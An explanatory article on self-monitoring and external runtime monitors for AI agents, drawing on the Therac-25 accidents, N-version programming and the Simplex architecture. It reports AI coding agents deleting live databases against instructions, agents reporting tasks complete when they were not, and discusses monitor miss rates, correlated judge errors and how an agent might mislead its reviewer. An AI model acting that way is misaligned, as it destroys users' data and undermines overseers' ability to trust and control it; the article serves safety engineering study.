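# Self-Monitoring and External Runtime Monitors as Safety Tripwires for AI Agents

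## What self-monitoring and external monitors are

An AI agent is a system, usually built on a language model, that pursues a task over many steps by using tools to run commands, edit files and call other programs. A safety tripwire for such an agent is a condition, fixed in advance, that triggers an alarm, a block, a halt or a change of controller when it is met. In self-monitoring, the agent carries the tripwire itself and checks each action it has chosen. An external runtime monitor is a separate component that observes the agent while it runs and can raise an alarm or intervene. Engineers of reactors, aircraft and railways built automatic safety checks long before language models existed, and much of the vocabulary comes from them.

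### One deletion and three ways to stop it

On April 24, 2026, an AI agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small software company. The agent was the coding tool Cursor, running Anthropic's language model Claude Opus 4.6, and it deleted the database with a single call to the company's cloud provider, Railway, according to Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*. The OECD's incident record, *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), reports a 30-hour outage. According to Railway's account, given in Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, the agent was trying to fix something unrelated when it found an access token (a stored key that identifies its holder to a service) on the user's machine and used it to send Railway a delete command for the storage volume. The token was valid for everything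 in the account, so Railway's servers ran the deletion at once. Railway later recovered the data.

The agent could have stopped itself. Chandler (2026), in *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes Company's Entire Database, Admits to Violating Guardrails*, reports that it had instructions not to run destructive or irreversible commands unless someone explicitly asked. To follow them, the agent had to check whether the command was destructive and whether anyone had asked for it. The command was destructive and nobody had asked for it, but the agent sent it anyway and named the principles it had broken only afterwards. In an earlier case, Fortune (2025) reported that an agent from the software company Replit had wiped a live database during a declared freeze on changes.

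A second model could have stopped the PocketOS deletion. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, a separate language model can read the user's messages and the agent's proposed commands, and decide whether to block a command before it runs. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* lists searching credential stores for usable tokens and mass-deleting cloud storage among the default block rules. A reviewer with these rules would have had two chances to intervene, once at the token and once at the deletion. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a similar case inside the company. During a long session, Claude queued deletions that would have shut down training jobs running on hundreds of processors, and the reviewer flagged the commands before they ran.

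A fixed rule outside both models could also have stopped it. Railway already had one on its website, where a deletion waits 48 hours and the user can undo it. The programming interface that the agent called in April had no such delay, though Railway has since added it. The rule requires no judgement because it delays every deletion equally, whatever the agent's reasoning. But it works only if it covers every route to deletion.

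### The parts of a tripwire

Any tripwire has something it observes, a test it applies and an action it triggers. For example, *ORBIT* (2026), a framework for testing the safety of groups of agents, includes a monitor that passes one message or tool call at a time to a small judge model, with no history. The judge returns a suspiciousness score between 0 and 1, and the software blocks the action if the score reaches a threshold, 0.5 by default.

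A monitor like that cannot detect ten innocuous steps that add up to a harmful one. To catch those, it has to test the trace, the sequence of events it has seen so far. Claude Code does a simple version of this. After three refusals in a row, or twenty in a session, the software stops the agent and calls in the user. The test can also involve time. *One Monitor Does Not Fit All* (2026) simulates an incident-response system in which a formal rule blocks destructive repairs if approval is missing or too old.

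A monitor can raise an alarm while the agent keeps running, block a single step, end the run, or hand control to a simpler component that engineers have verified. Handing over control in this way is the idea behind the Simplex architecture in control engineering.

Designers also have to decide what happens when the monitor crashes, times out or gets contradictory readings. A fail-safe default is a harmless outcome chosen beforehand for that situation. Knight and Leveson, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, mention a Swedish railway system that runs two programs side by side and turns the signals red if their results differ. Red is a good default because a stopped train is usually safe. For a database, the equivalent is to keep the data, and the simplified code that Abdelwahab published for Railway's deletion process uses delayed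 deletion as its starting value. A safe default is much harder to design for an aircraft in flight, because it can't simply stop.

### Degrees of independence

Suppose an agent attempts a harmful deletion in one session out of a thousand, and its monitor misses one harmful action in ten. If the monitor's misses are independent of the agent's errors, a harmful deletion gets through in one session out of ten thousand. If the monitor fails on exactly the cases where the agent fails, the rate stays at one in a thousand.

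In the second situation, one fault disables both a system and the check on it, which engineers call a common-cause failure. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Branch Technical Position 7-19* (2024), which guides the agency's own reviewers, lists conditions that make such failures more likely in digital safety systems: identical requirements or designs, identical copies of software, and unidentified dependencies, especially where systems share resources.

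A monitor's independence is the degree to which its inputs, computation, design and authority are separate from those of the system it watches. A monitor can be well separated in one of these respects and hardly at all in another.

| Check | Inputs | Computation | Design | Authority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-review | Everything the agent has read and written | Same model, same run | Same training | Only the agent's own choice to stop |
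| Fresh copy of the same model | Whatever the designers pass to it | Same model, new run | Same training | Can block, if the surrounding software enforces its answer |
| Different model | Whatever the designers pass to it | Separate model | Different training, often on similar data | As for a fresh copy |
| Probe (a small classifier) | The agent's internal activations | Separate classifier, dependent on the agent's own processing | Trained separately, for that agent | Alarm or block, through surrounding software |
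| Formal rule | Recorded facts about actions and state | Ordinary code | Written from a specification | Block, at the points it controls |
| Hardware interlock | A physical quantity, through its own switch or sensor | A circuit or mechanism | Separate engineering | Makes the action physically impossible |

A fresh copy starts without the conversation that may have misled the agent, but it keeps every blind spot from training, and it fits the NRC's phrase "identical copies of software" rather well. The evidence suggests that switching to a different model is a smaller improvement than it appears. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared models on multiple-choice questions. On one leaderboard, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with the third expected by chance. Errors overlapped more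 between models from the same company and, regardless of company, between more accurate models.

Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, put current models in the role of judges choosing the better of two responses. GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, from three different companies, were each right 91–93% of the time, yet all three made the same error together 7.7 times as often as independence would predict. The average correlation between their errors was 0.56. The paper converts such a figure into an effective number of independent judges,

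$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)\bar\rho},$$

where $n$ is the number of judges and $\bar\rho$ the average correlation. For these three it comes to about 1.4. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) has its result in the title: nine judges from seven model families, on a different task, carried roughly two votes' worth of independent information. None of these experiments had models watching an agent's actions, so the numbers themselves may not transfer. Hossain and colleagues also found that frontier models shared far fewer errors with small open models, but the small models were much less accurate. A designer may have to trade one virtue against the other.

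People have the same problem. In the 1980s Knight and Leveson had 27 students at two universities write the same program separately, then ran a million tests. On 1,255 of the tests, at least two programs failed. If the failures had been independent, this would have happened on about 126. Four of the programmers made the same mistake about comparing angles.

A formal rule avoids most of this because it doesn't reason the way a model does, but it can still lose its independence through its inputs. If the rule depends on whether the user approved, and the agent fills in the answer, it only checks the agent's report. In *One Monitor Does Not Fit All*, the application's code validates the approval, and the model supplies none of the facts the rule relies on.

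### Error rates and reaction time

A monitor's miss rate is the share of harmful actions it lets through, and its false alarm rate is the share of harmless actions it flags or blocks. Anthropic measured both for the Claude Code reviewer, on different samples. The reviewer blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary tool calls by employees and let through 17% of 52 real actions in which the agent had overstepped what the user wanted. Lowering one rate tends to raise the other. The reviewer's quick first stage, tuned to err towards blocking, missed only 6.6% of the overreaching actions but flagged 8.5% of the ordinary ones.

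A low false alarm rate is easy to misread because the two percentages have different denominators. If, hypothetically, one action in 10,000 were harmful, a monitor with a 0.4% false alarm rate would raise about 40 false alarms for every harmful action.

Reaction time is the interval between the condition being met and the intervention taking effect. Checks in ordinary code can be very fast. A monitor in *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (2026) makes no model calls and takes a median of 7 microseconds per trace, against 3.6 seconds for the agent's own model. However, it was poor at spotting wrong answers, and in a live trial it did no better than abstaining at random. A reviewer that rules before a command runs can be slower, because the command waits. A monitor that reads logs afterwards has to act before the damage is done, and the PocketOS deletion took nine seconds. Railway's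 48-hour delay in effect gives everyone else more time to react.

### Proofs, statistical bounds and measured rates

A proof shows that, given certain assumptions, the bad outcome cannot happen. In one approach, described in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021), a tutorial on monitors for control systems, engineers work out in advance a set of states that the machine can always be kept inside, and the monitor intervenes to keep it there. The monitor is designed separately from the main controller, so the controller can be as complex as needed. The proof depends on the mathematical description of the machine being correct. Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues (2026) reviewed 38 studies in *Toward Safe LLM Agents* and judged runtime monitoring the most mature way to enforce safety in language-model agents, but found that its guarantees so far cover only single steps or short horizons.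 For example, one can prove that a piece of code won't delete a volume before 48 hours are up, but nobody has a comparable proof that a whole task will do no harm.

A statistical bound puts an upper limit on how often a system fails, with a stated confidence. Six of Knight and Leveson's 27 programs never failed in their million tests. A program with failure probability $p$ passes $n$ independent tests with probability $(1-p)^n$. Setting that to 0.05 gives $p \approx 3/n$, so if one of these programs had been chosen before testing, its million passes would support 95% confidence that it fails on fewer than three inputs per million. This holds only if future inputs come from the same distribution as the tests, which is not the case when someone deliberately picks inputs to get past a monitor.

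A miss rate means very little without its test set, because it describes only what happened on that sample. Anthropic's 17% is about nine misses out of 52. Even if those 52 were a random sample, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. But they came from sessions where an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it later, so the sample isn't random and leaves out harmful actions that nobody noticed. The same reviewer missed 5.7% of 1,000 synthetic attempts to send data outside.

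### The case for each side

The main argument for self-monitoring is that the agent has information an external monitor may lack, including the whole conversation, the files it has read and its plan for the next steps. Railway's servers received a valid token and a delete command, exactly what a routine script would have sent. The Claude Code reviewer isn't given the results that tools return to the agent, so it can't tell whether the agent looked up or made up the name of a job it is trying to cancel. Anthropic argues that an agent can do what users want only if it can recognise when to stop and ask, though one that stopped at every doubt would lose most of its usefulness. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (Anthropic, 2026), a study of Claude Code sessions, found that Claude paused for clarification more often than users interrupted it, and that 11% of its stops were to get approval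 before acting. Anthropic acknowledges that the data can't show whether Claude stopped at the right moments.

It's also unclear how much of this information an agent can use when it checks itself. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) says the evidence that models have privileged access to their own states is mixed and suggests limited access at best. It also cites agents that reported tasks as complete when the state of the system showed they were not.

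The argument for an external monitor is that it need not share the agent's errors or motives. Anthropic gives four reasons why an agent might take a dangerous action, and each can also make a self-check fail. An overeager agent would check its work with the same judgement that led it to overreach. An agent that has mistaken a live database for a test copy will probably make the same mistake when it checks. Instructions planted in a file or web page can compromise both the agent and its self-check. And a model pursuing a goal of its own, which Anthropic says it doesn't currently see in practice, would have a reason to approve its own dangerous actions.

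To protect that separation, Anthropic hides the agent's prose from the reviewer so that the agent can't talk it into a bad decision. In tests, adding the prose and tool results back made the reviewer worse at catching overreach. But hiding the agent's account also removes context, and the reviewer struggles with questions that depend on context. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the reviewer correctly identified the danger but was wrong about whether the user had agreed to it.

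## The Therac-25 and software that checked itself

Between June 1985 and January 1987, a radiotherapy machine called the Therac-25 gave six patients massive overdoses of radiation, and three of them died from the effects. The same program ran the machine and carried out most of its safety checks, which makes the accidents an early case of self-monitoring. The system was simple enough that investigators could trace faults to single variables. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) reconstructs the accidents from lawsuits and the files of US and Canadian regulators.

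### How software replaced the interlocks

Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL) designed the Therac-25 to treat shallow tumours with an electron beam and deeper ones with X-rays. To make X-rays, the machine fired electrons at a target, then used a filter to even out the X-ray beam. The filter absorbed so much that the electron beam current had to be about 100 times higher than in electron mode. A rotating turntable carried the equipment for each mode. In a third position, it held a mirror for lining up the patient, and the beam should have been off. The main hazard was the beam running at the X-ray mode's current with the wrong part of the turntable in its path.

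Manufacturers had traditionally guarded against this with interlocks, which are switches or mechanisms that keep the beam off unless the right equipment is in place. The earlier Therac-20, which AECL built with a French partner, had mechanical interlocks and separate circuits that monitored the beam, because the partners had added a computer to a machine that already worked without one. For the Therac-25, AECL decided not to duplicate all this hardware and gave many of its functions to software, which read the turntable's position from three small switches. AECL's 1983 safety analysis left out programming errors and put the probability of the computer selecting the wrong energy at $10^{-11}$, without justifying the number.

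### The data-entry fault

On March 21, 1986, an operator at the East Texas Cancer Center in Tyler typed "x" for X-ray when the prescription called for electrons. In less than eight seconds, she moved the cursor up, changed the letter to "e" and pressed return until she was back at the bottom of the screen. The screen showed "beam ready", and she turned the beam on.

The Therac-25's software ran several tasks at once, which communicated through shared variables. One task read the keyboard and stored the chosen mode and energy in two bytes. Another used the low byte to move the turntable. The data-entry routine used the high byte to look up the beam settings, then set a series of magnets, which took about eight seconds. The routine was supposed to check for edits during that time and restart if it found any. But it checked only while a certain flag was on, and the code cleared that flag after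 the first of several delays. Edits made during the rest of the eight seconds had no effect on the beam settings.

Once the magnets were ready, the routine checked another variable to see whether the operator had finished. This variable recorded only that the cursor had reached the bottom line at some point, which it had done before the correction. The program therefore went ahead with the turntable in position for electrons and the beam set for X-rays. Programmers call this a race condition, because the result depends on the order in which concurrent tasks act. Leveson and Turner found no sign that the software checked for a mismatch between the two settings.

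Three weeks later the same operator made the same correction, and a second patient received a fatal dose. The hospital's physicist, Fritz Hager, worked out with her that the fault depended on typing speed. AECL's engineer could not reproduce it until Hager explained how quickly to type. The company then wrote to hospitals telling them to remove the cap of the up-arrow key and tape the switch contacts open.

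### The counter that overflowed

The second known fault was in a safety check. At Yakima Valley Memorial Hospital on January 17, 1987, an operator turned the turntable to the mirror position to line up a patient, then gave the "set" command to bring it back for treatment. While the machine was getting ready, its software ran a set-up test several hundred times, and each pass added one to a variable called Class3. A separate housekeeping task checked the turntable's position only if Class3 was not zero.

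Class3 was a single byte, which can hold only values from 0 to 255. On every 256th pass it rolled over to zero, and the software skipped the check. The operator gave the command during one of those passes, and the beam came on at full energy with the turntable still in the mirror position. AECL fixed this by setting Class3 to a fixed nonzero value on each pass instead of incrementing it.

### Why the dose readings were low

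In the accidents where investigators recovered a console reading, it was far below the dose the patient received. For comparison, a typical single treatment is about 200 rads.

| Accident | Console reading | Later estimate | Reason for the low reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hamilton, July 1985 | No dose | 13,000–17,000 rads | Never established; possibly the same as at Yakima |
| Tyler, March 1986 | 6 monitor units out of 202 requested | 16,500–25,000 rads | The beam saturated the detectors |
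| Yakima, January 1987 | 7 rads, all from two earlier film exposures | 8,000–10,000 rads | The mirror position had no detector |

The detectors were ion chambers mounted on the turntable. At Tyler the beam was too concentrated for them to measure, so they gave a low reading. At Yakima there was no chamber in the beam, because the designers had not expected a beam with the turntable in that position. More careful software would still have received incorrect readings.

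The machine did shut itself down at Tyler, but only after three consecutive high readings, which took 0.3 seconds. By then the patient had received the overdose. The console showed "Malfunction 54", which according to an AECL technician meant that the dose was either too high or too low. It also classed the event as a "pause", so the operator could resume treatment with a single key. She did, and the beam hit the patient again. Operators had seen so many harmless alarms that they treated them as a nuisance, and a real one looked routine. A therapist at another clinic reported an average of 40 dose-rate malfunctions on some days.

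### The same fault on the Therac-20

After the Tyler accidents, Frank Borger, a physicist in Chicago, tested whether the older Therac-20 had the same fault. His centre used one to teach students, and he had noticed that fuses blew and breakers tripped whenever a new class started, sometimes three times a week. New students made unusual edits at the console, and Borger found that particular editing sequences coincided with the blown fuses. He traced the problem to the bug that had caused the Tyler overdoses. Leveson and Turner explain that the Therac-20's separate protective circuits kept the beam off, so the fault was only a nuisance.

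The two machines shared software routines and a fault, but patients were hurt only on the one without the independent circuits. This is about as close as the record comes to a controlled comparison, though the machines differed in other ways and Borger's finding concerns only the data-entry fault. It is still much better evidence for a separate check than the accidents alone, which could equally be used to argue for better programming.

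### Common-cause failure

An accident of this kind needs a fault $F$ in the controller and a miss $M$ by the check. The probability of both is

$$P(F \text{ and } M) = P(F)\,P(M \mid F).$$

In a common-cause failure $P(M \mid F)$ can be close to one, however low the check's overall miss rate $P(M)$ is.

At Tyler, the data-entry routine that missed the edit also marked data entry as complete. At Yakima, one counter both marked the machine as not ready and determined whether the position check would run. A single fault could therefore defeat each check, even though each appeared to add a layer of protection. When AECL redid its safety analysis after the accidents, it counted any combination of software faults as one event. If software had started a problem, AECL gave no credit for other software that might have contained it. Leveson and Turner considered this rule reasonable and conservative.

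A defender of self-monitoring could object that the Therac-25's self-checks were just bad ones. Leveson (2017) similarly writes in *The Therac-25*, a retrospective on the case, that the software had no self-checks that would have detected its problems. A few lines of code comparing the beam setting with the turntable setting would probably have prevented the Tyler overdoses. So the accidents show that a self-check can fail along with the system it checks, but not how often this happens. The Tyler machine had treated more than 500 patients over two years before the first overdose there.

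A separate check can still miss problems if its designers worked from the same mistaken idea of what the machine should do. According to Leveson and Turner, most computer-related accidents come from flawed requirements, such as a situation nobody provided for, and coding errors like those in the Therac-25 are the exception.

### Hardware fails too

AECL first blamed the Hamilton accident on a faulty position switch, though it never reproduced the failure. Leveson and Turner think software was the more likely cause, but the investigation did find weaknesses in the hardware. A single broken connection could give the computer an ambiguous turntable position, and the plunger that locked the turntable could extend when the table was well out of place. AECL redesigned the switch logic and claimed a safety improvement of at least five orders of magnitude. The next overdose, the first of two at Yakima,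 happened about three months later on a machine with the new design.

In 1985, the Canadian regulator and a consultant for the Hamilton clinic both asked for an independent sensor on the turntable. AECL did not agree to one until 1987, when it also agreed to add a circuit that stopped the beam after a single pulse of excessive radiation. The two devices covered different faults. The position sensor would not have caught the Tyler error, because the turntable was correctly placed for electrons. The pulse circuit relied on the ion chambers, so it would probably have been little use with the turntable at the mirror. The US Food and Drug Administration still questioned the new sensor's reliability.

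Duplicating hardware doesn't remove the problem either. Knight and Leveson mention an aircraft that crashed because one mode of vibration affected every part of a triply redundant system. The Therac-20's circuits protected patients because they didn't depend on the faulty program. In her retrospective, Leveson warns that software often controls the hardware backups that survive today, which can bring that dependence back.

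### Twenty-seven versions of one program

N-version programming is another way to seek independence. Separate teams write the same program from one specification, all the versions run in parallel, and the system uses the majority answer. The predicted gain in reliability depends on the versions failing independently. Knight and Leveson tested that assumption in 1986 with 27 programs written by students.

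The program was a small anti-missile system that decided from radar data whether to launch an interceptor. Each version first had to pass 200 random tests. The experimenters used a different set for each version, so that the screening wouldn't filter out shared faults. In the main run they counted a failure whenever any of a version's 241 outputs differed from those of a trusted reference program. If version $i$ fails with probability $p_i$ and failures are independent, the probability that two or more versions fail on the same test is

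$$P_{\text{more}} = 1 - \prod_i (1-p_i) - \sum_i p_i \prod_{j \ne i}(1-p_j).$$

The subtracted terms are the probabilities of no failure and of exactly one failure. With the measured failure rates, the formula gives the predicted total of about 126 joint failures. There were 1,255, about 100 standard deviations higher. On two tests, eight versions failed together.

Some of the shared mistakes were ordinary gaps in reasoning. For example, more than one programmer checked whether three points lay on a straight line by testing for an angle of zero, and forgot 180 degrees. Shared teaching doesn't explain the pattern, because every common fault Knight and Leveson examined involved programs from both universities. *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* explains that versions with seemingly unrelated faults could also fail together, because certain inputs led each program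 into a difficult part of the problem.

The reply answers Algirdas Avizienis, a leading advocate of N-version programming, who had called their programming process casual and the problem too small. They pointed out that a NASA study using a development method close to the one he favoured had also found dependent failures. They conceded the experiment's limits, including its use of students, and said they had never claimed that N-version programming should not be used.

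Their own figures show why diverse versions might be worth using. A single version failed on average 0.0007 of the time, while three versions voting failed 0.00004 of the time, a rate more than fifteen times lower. If the versions had failed independently, though, the published failure counts would put the voting figure near 0.000001, about forty times lower than the observed rate. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2000), in *N-version design Versus one Good Version*, also concluded from the known experiments that diverse software is more reliable on average than a single version.

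*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated Knight and Leveson's experiment with coding agents. Agents from several companies received the original specification, and the 48 programs that passed the screening were tested. There were 429 joint failures, where about 115 were expected. Voting in threes cut the average number of failures per million tests from 387 to 131, and 11,844 of the 17,296 possible trios never failed. The paper traces many shared failures to hard or ambiguous parts of the specification, whereas Knight and Leveson had not blamed the specification for theirs. If ambiguity is the cause, a monitor that works from the same instructions as the agent may not help much.

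Whether diversity is enough depends on how rare failures must be. In US aviation practice, the strictest requirement is taken to mean no more than $10^{-9}$ failures per hour. Demonstrating that rate with 95% confidence would take about three billion hours of testing without a failure. In *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, Butler and Finelli argue that experiments cannot justify assuming that failures are independent when they must be this rare.

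### Where the comparison with learned systems stops

The Therac-25 ran the same code each time. Hager could investigate Malfunction 54 because the right keystrokes at the right speed reproduced it, and AECL could change the code once it had found the variables involved. A learned agent's bad judgement usually can't be traced to one line of code, and the agent may act differently when given the same task twice. Its errors can also come from what it reads, including text that someone has planted to mislead it. A race condition doesn't pursue a goal or adapt to a monitor, so the accidents don't show what happens when the monitored system might do either.

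The Therac-25 case also doesn't rule out that a learned agent would be better at checking itself. The machine's software could make only the comparisons its programmer had written, while an agent might notice a problem that nobody anticipated. We would need experiments on agents to find out whether they do this reliably.

The Therac-20's hardware interlocks will also be hard to copy for AI agents. A switch can detect whether a turntable is in place, and a beam at X-ray strength without its filter is dangerous for every patient. But users sometimes ask an agent to delete a database, and no switch can detect whether they did.

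## The Simplex architecture and its safety guarantee

An interlock like the Therac-20's can only keep a machine from acting, which is little help on an aircraft in flight. The Simplex architecture instead gives the machine two controllers. A capable but unverified advanced controller normally runs the machine, and a simple, verified safe controller takes over before the advanced controller can do harm. A test called the switching rule determines which controller has authority, based on the recoverable region, the set of states from which the safe controller can still prevent harm.

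Lui Sha and colleagues developed Simplex in the 1990s. Under a few assumptions, the machine provably stays safe whatever the advanced controller does.

### Upgrading software on a running plant

Simplex was originally meant to make software upgrades less frightening. *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems* (Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi, 1995) describes a factory whose research department had found a way to improve yield and quality. The software changes were simple, but the technician who had written the control programs was gone, and the last attempt to modify them had brought the whole process down. The line manager opposed the improvement, and the factory never adopted it.

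The standard practice of running copies of the same software on redundant computers and using the majority's output didn't solve the problem. If engineers upgrade a minority of the copies, the rest outvote them, however good the upgrade is. If they upgrade the majority, a bug in the upgrade makes the system fail. Sha and colleagues called this the upgrade paradox. Their solution was to let the programs behave differently and judge each by whether the plant stays within its limits. They compared this to the oxygen mask on an airliner, which works nothing like a pressurised cabin but also keeps passengers alive.

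In this design, a new control program first runs alongside the old one. It receives live data and computes commands, which the system monitors but doesn't use. Once the new program's output has settled, the system turns off the old program and starts using the new one's commands. A separate safety unit handles all the new program's outside communication, so the unit can cut it off.

They demonstrated this on an inverted pendulum, a rod that falls over unless the cart beneath it keeps moving to balance it. Audience members rewrote the control software while it was running and added whatever bugs they liked. *The simplex architecture for safe on-line control system upgrades* (Seto, Krogh and colleagues, 1998) applied the method to a vapour-deposition system of the kind used to make semiconductors. Demonstrations like these can't cover every possible bug, so the case for Simplex depends on the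 proof.

### One simple part instead of several complex ones

In his 2001 paper "Using Simplicity to Control Complexity", Sha questioned the common belief that diverse software is robust software. The argument starts from a small model, which Foo, in *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*, a set of slides on the paper, lays out. Complexity breeds bugs, effort removes them, and budgets are finite. A program's reliability over a time $t$ is then

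$$R(t) = e^{-kCt/E},$$

where $C$ is the program's complexity, $E$ the development effort and $k$ a constant. Set $k$, $C$ and $t$ to 1. A single team with the whole budget produces a program with reliability $e^{-1/E}$. Three teams with a third of the budget each produce programs with reliability $p = e^{-3/E}$, and a majority of them is right with probability $3p^2 - 2p^3$. For $E = 10$ the single program is about 90% reliable and the trio about 83%, even though the formula generously assumes independent failures.

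Whether the single program does better than the trio depends on the budget, though according to Foo it does better nearly all the time. In this model the trio is more reliable once the single program's reliability exceeds about 96%, and safety-critical software has to be far more reliable than that. The dependent failures that Knight and Leveson measured are a stronger objection to relying on voting. Sha's proposal, which doesn't depend on the model, is to have one component simple enough to verify and make it responsible for whatever must not go wrong.

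Sha (2008), in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, explains the idea with sorting. Suppose engineers can verify bubble sort, which is slow, but not a much faster program. They run the fast program through a verified layer that lets it rearrange the items but not add, delete or change any. When it finishes, a check tests whether the list is in order. If it isn't, or if the fast program runs out of time, bubble sort sorts the list. The result is always correct, and usually quick if the fast program is good.

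This works because a sorted list is easy to recognise. There may be no way to tell whether an aircraft's rudder command is right, but engineers can often work out where it would leave the aircraft. Sha's rule is to reject any command that might lead to instability and allow the rest, even if they might not be right.

His real-world example is the Boeing 777. Its normal flight controller is sophisticated software written for that aircraft, while its secondary controller is based on the control laws of the older 747, which had been in use for more than 25 years. The normal controller should keep the 777 within the range of conditions that the secondary one can handle. The 747's long service is good evidence that the secondary controller is reliable, but doesn't prove it.

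### The guarantee and its proof

Engineers call a state admissible if it violates none of the machine's safety limits. Switching controllers at the edge of the admissible states would be too late, like braking a car right before it hits a wall. Crenshaw (2008), in *Architecture Reference Models for Early Safety Analysis*, a dissertation supervised by Sha, gives the example of a car that is safe now but will not be in one second, because it is three metres from a wall and moving towards it at three metres per second.

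The recoverable region $\mathcal{R}$ allows for this. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) defines it as a set of admissible states such that, if the safe controller takes over in any of them, all future states are also in $\mathcal{R}$.

Let $T$ be the time between checks and $x_k$ the machine's state at check $k$. Under the switching rule, the advanced controller may act until the next check only if every state it could bring about from $x_k$ within time $T$ is in $\mathcal{R}$. Otherwise the safe controller acts.

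The guarantee is that a machine which starts in $\mathcal{R}$ never enters an inadmissible state. The proof is by induction. Suppose $x_k$ is in $\mathcal{R}$. There are two cases:

- The advanced controller acts. The rule allowed this only because every state it could reach before the next check is in $\mathcal{R}$, and that includes $x_{k+1}$.
- The safe controller acts. By the definition of $\mathcal{R}$, every state it reaches is in $\mathcal{R}$, including $x_{k+1}$.

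Either way, the machine stays in $\mathcal{R}$ up to and including the next check. Since $x_0$ is in $\mathcal{R}$, it follows by induction that the machine always stays in $\mathcal{R}$, where every state is admissible.

The proof does not depend on how the advanced controller chooses its commands, so it holds even if that controller is buggy, badly trained or hostile. The engineers only need to know how far any command can move the machine in one interval. The guarantee does not ensure that the machine gets any work done, since a safe controller that parks the machine forever satisfies it.

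A variant of the rule doesn't require computing $\mathcal{R}$ in advance. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (Abdi, Mancuso and colleagues, 2017) describes software that predicts what would happen if the advanced controller acted for one more interval and the safe controller acted from then on. If any predicted state is inadmissible, the software doesn't let the advanced controller act for that interval. *Real-time reachability for verified simplex design* covers how to do such calculations at runtime.

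### Finding the region with a Lyapunov function or a barrier certificate

A Lyapunov function is a quantity, rather like energy, that keeps falling while the safe controller is in charge. Abdi and colleagues explain how it yields a recoverable region. Engineers approximate the machine by linear equations, $\dot{x} = Ax + Bu$, where $x$ is the deviation from the desired state and $u$ is the command. The safe controller sets $u = Kx$ for a fixed matrix $K$, which gives $\dot{x} = (A+BK)x$. The engineers then look for a positive-definite matrix $P$ such that $V(x) = x^\top P x$ always falls:

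$$\dot{V} = x^\top\left[(A+BK)^\top P + P(A+BK)\right]x < 0 \quad \text{for all } x \neq 0.$$

The states with $V(x) < 1$ form an ellipsoid around the desired state. A machine that starts inside it can't leave under the safe controller, because $V$ would have to rise to 1. The ellipsoid must also fit within the safety limits. If each limit has the form $a_i^\top x \le 1$, the ellipsoid fits when $a_i^\top P^{-1} a_i \le 1$ for every $i$. Optimisation software can find $K$ and $P$ together while accounting for motor and sensor limits.

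An ellipsoid rarely fills the whole space that the limits allow. The safe controller could often handle states outside the ellipsoid, so a rule based on it takes control away from the advanced controller more often than necessary.

A barrier certificate is more flexible than a Lyapunov function because the machine doesn't have to return to a desired state. It is a function $h(x)$ that is negative at every inadmissible state and, once nonnegative, stays nonnegative under the safe controller. The second property holds if $\dot{h} \ge 0$ everywhere while the safe controller acts. The states with $h(x) \ge 0$ then form a recoverable region. Every Lyapunov function that fits the limits gives a barrier certificate, $h = 1 - V$, but many others exist. *An adaptive, provable correct simplex architecture* (Maderbacher, Schupp and colleagues, 2025) names barrier certificates and reachability analysis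 as the standard methods in recent work. Reachability analysis computes a set guaranteed to contain every state the machine can reach.

### A car, a wall and a slow monitor

Take a car at distance $d$ from a wall, moving towards it at speed $v$. The safe controller brakes at a constant rate $b$ until the car stops, which takes a distance of $v^2/(2b)$. This suggests the barrier certificate

$$h(d,v) = d - \frac{v^2}{2b}.$$

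$h$ is the distance that would remain between the car and the wall after an emergency stop. While the car brakes, $\dot{d} = -v$ and $\dot{v} = -b$, so $\dot{h} = -v + (v/b)\,b = 0$. The distance to the wall and the distance needed to stop shrink at the same rate, so a car that starts braking with $h \ge 0$ stops in time.

Now suppose the advanced controller can accelerate at up to $a$, and the monitor checks once every $T$ seconds. In the worst case the car covers $vT + aT^2/2$ before the next check and reaches a speed of $v + aT$. It must then still have room to stop. So the advanced controller keeps control only if

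$$d \ge vT + \frac{aT^2}{2} + \frac{(v+aT)^2}{2b}.$$

For $v = 10$ m/s, $a = 2$ m/s² and $b = 5$ m/s², the distances are:

| Time between checks | Covered before next check | Speed at next check | Braking distance from there | Total needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s (ideal) | 0 m | 10 m/s | 10.0 m | 10.0 m |
| 0.1 s | 1.0 m | 10.2 m/s | 10.4 m | 11.4 m |
| 0.5 s | 5.3 m | 11 m/s | 12.1 m | 17.4 m |
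| 1 s | 11.0 m | 12 m/s | 14.4 m | 25.4 m |

The extra distance compared with an ideal monitor is $(1 + a/b)(vT + aT^2/2)$. With these numbers, each metre the car travels between checks adds 1.4 metres to the margin, 1 metre for the travel itself and 0.4 metres to brake from the additional speed.

A slow monitor reduces performance but not safety, as long as the designers know how slow it is. At 20 metres from the wall, a car with a 0.1-second monitor is still under the advanced controller, while one with a 1-second monitor is already braking.

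A rule that takes account of the proposed command can be less strict. If the advanced controller proposes to coast for the next second, $a$ is zero and the car needs 20 metres instead of 25.4. This works only if the car coasts for the whole second. For machines with more complicated motion, designers often shrink the recoverable region by a margin based on the state's maximum rate of change and the time between checks. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* describes this cruder method.

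### What the proof assumes

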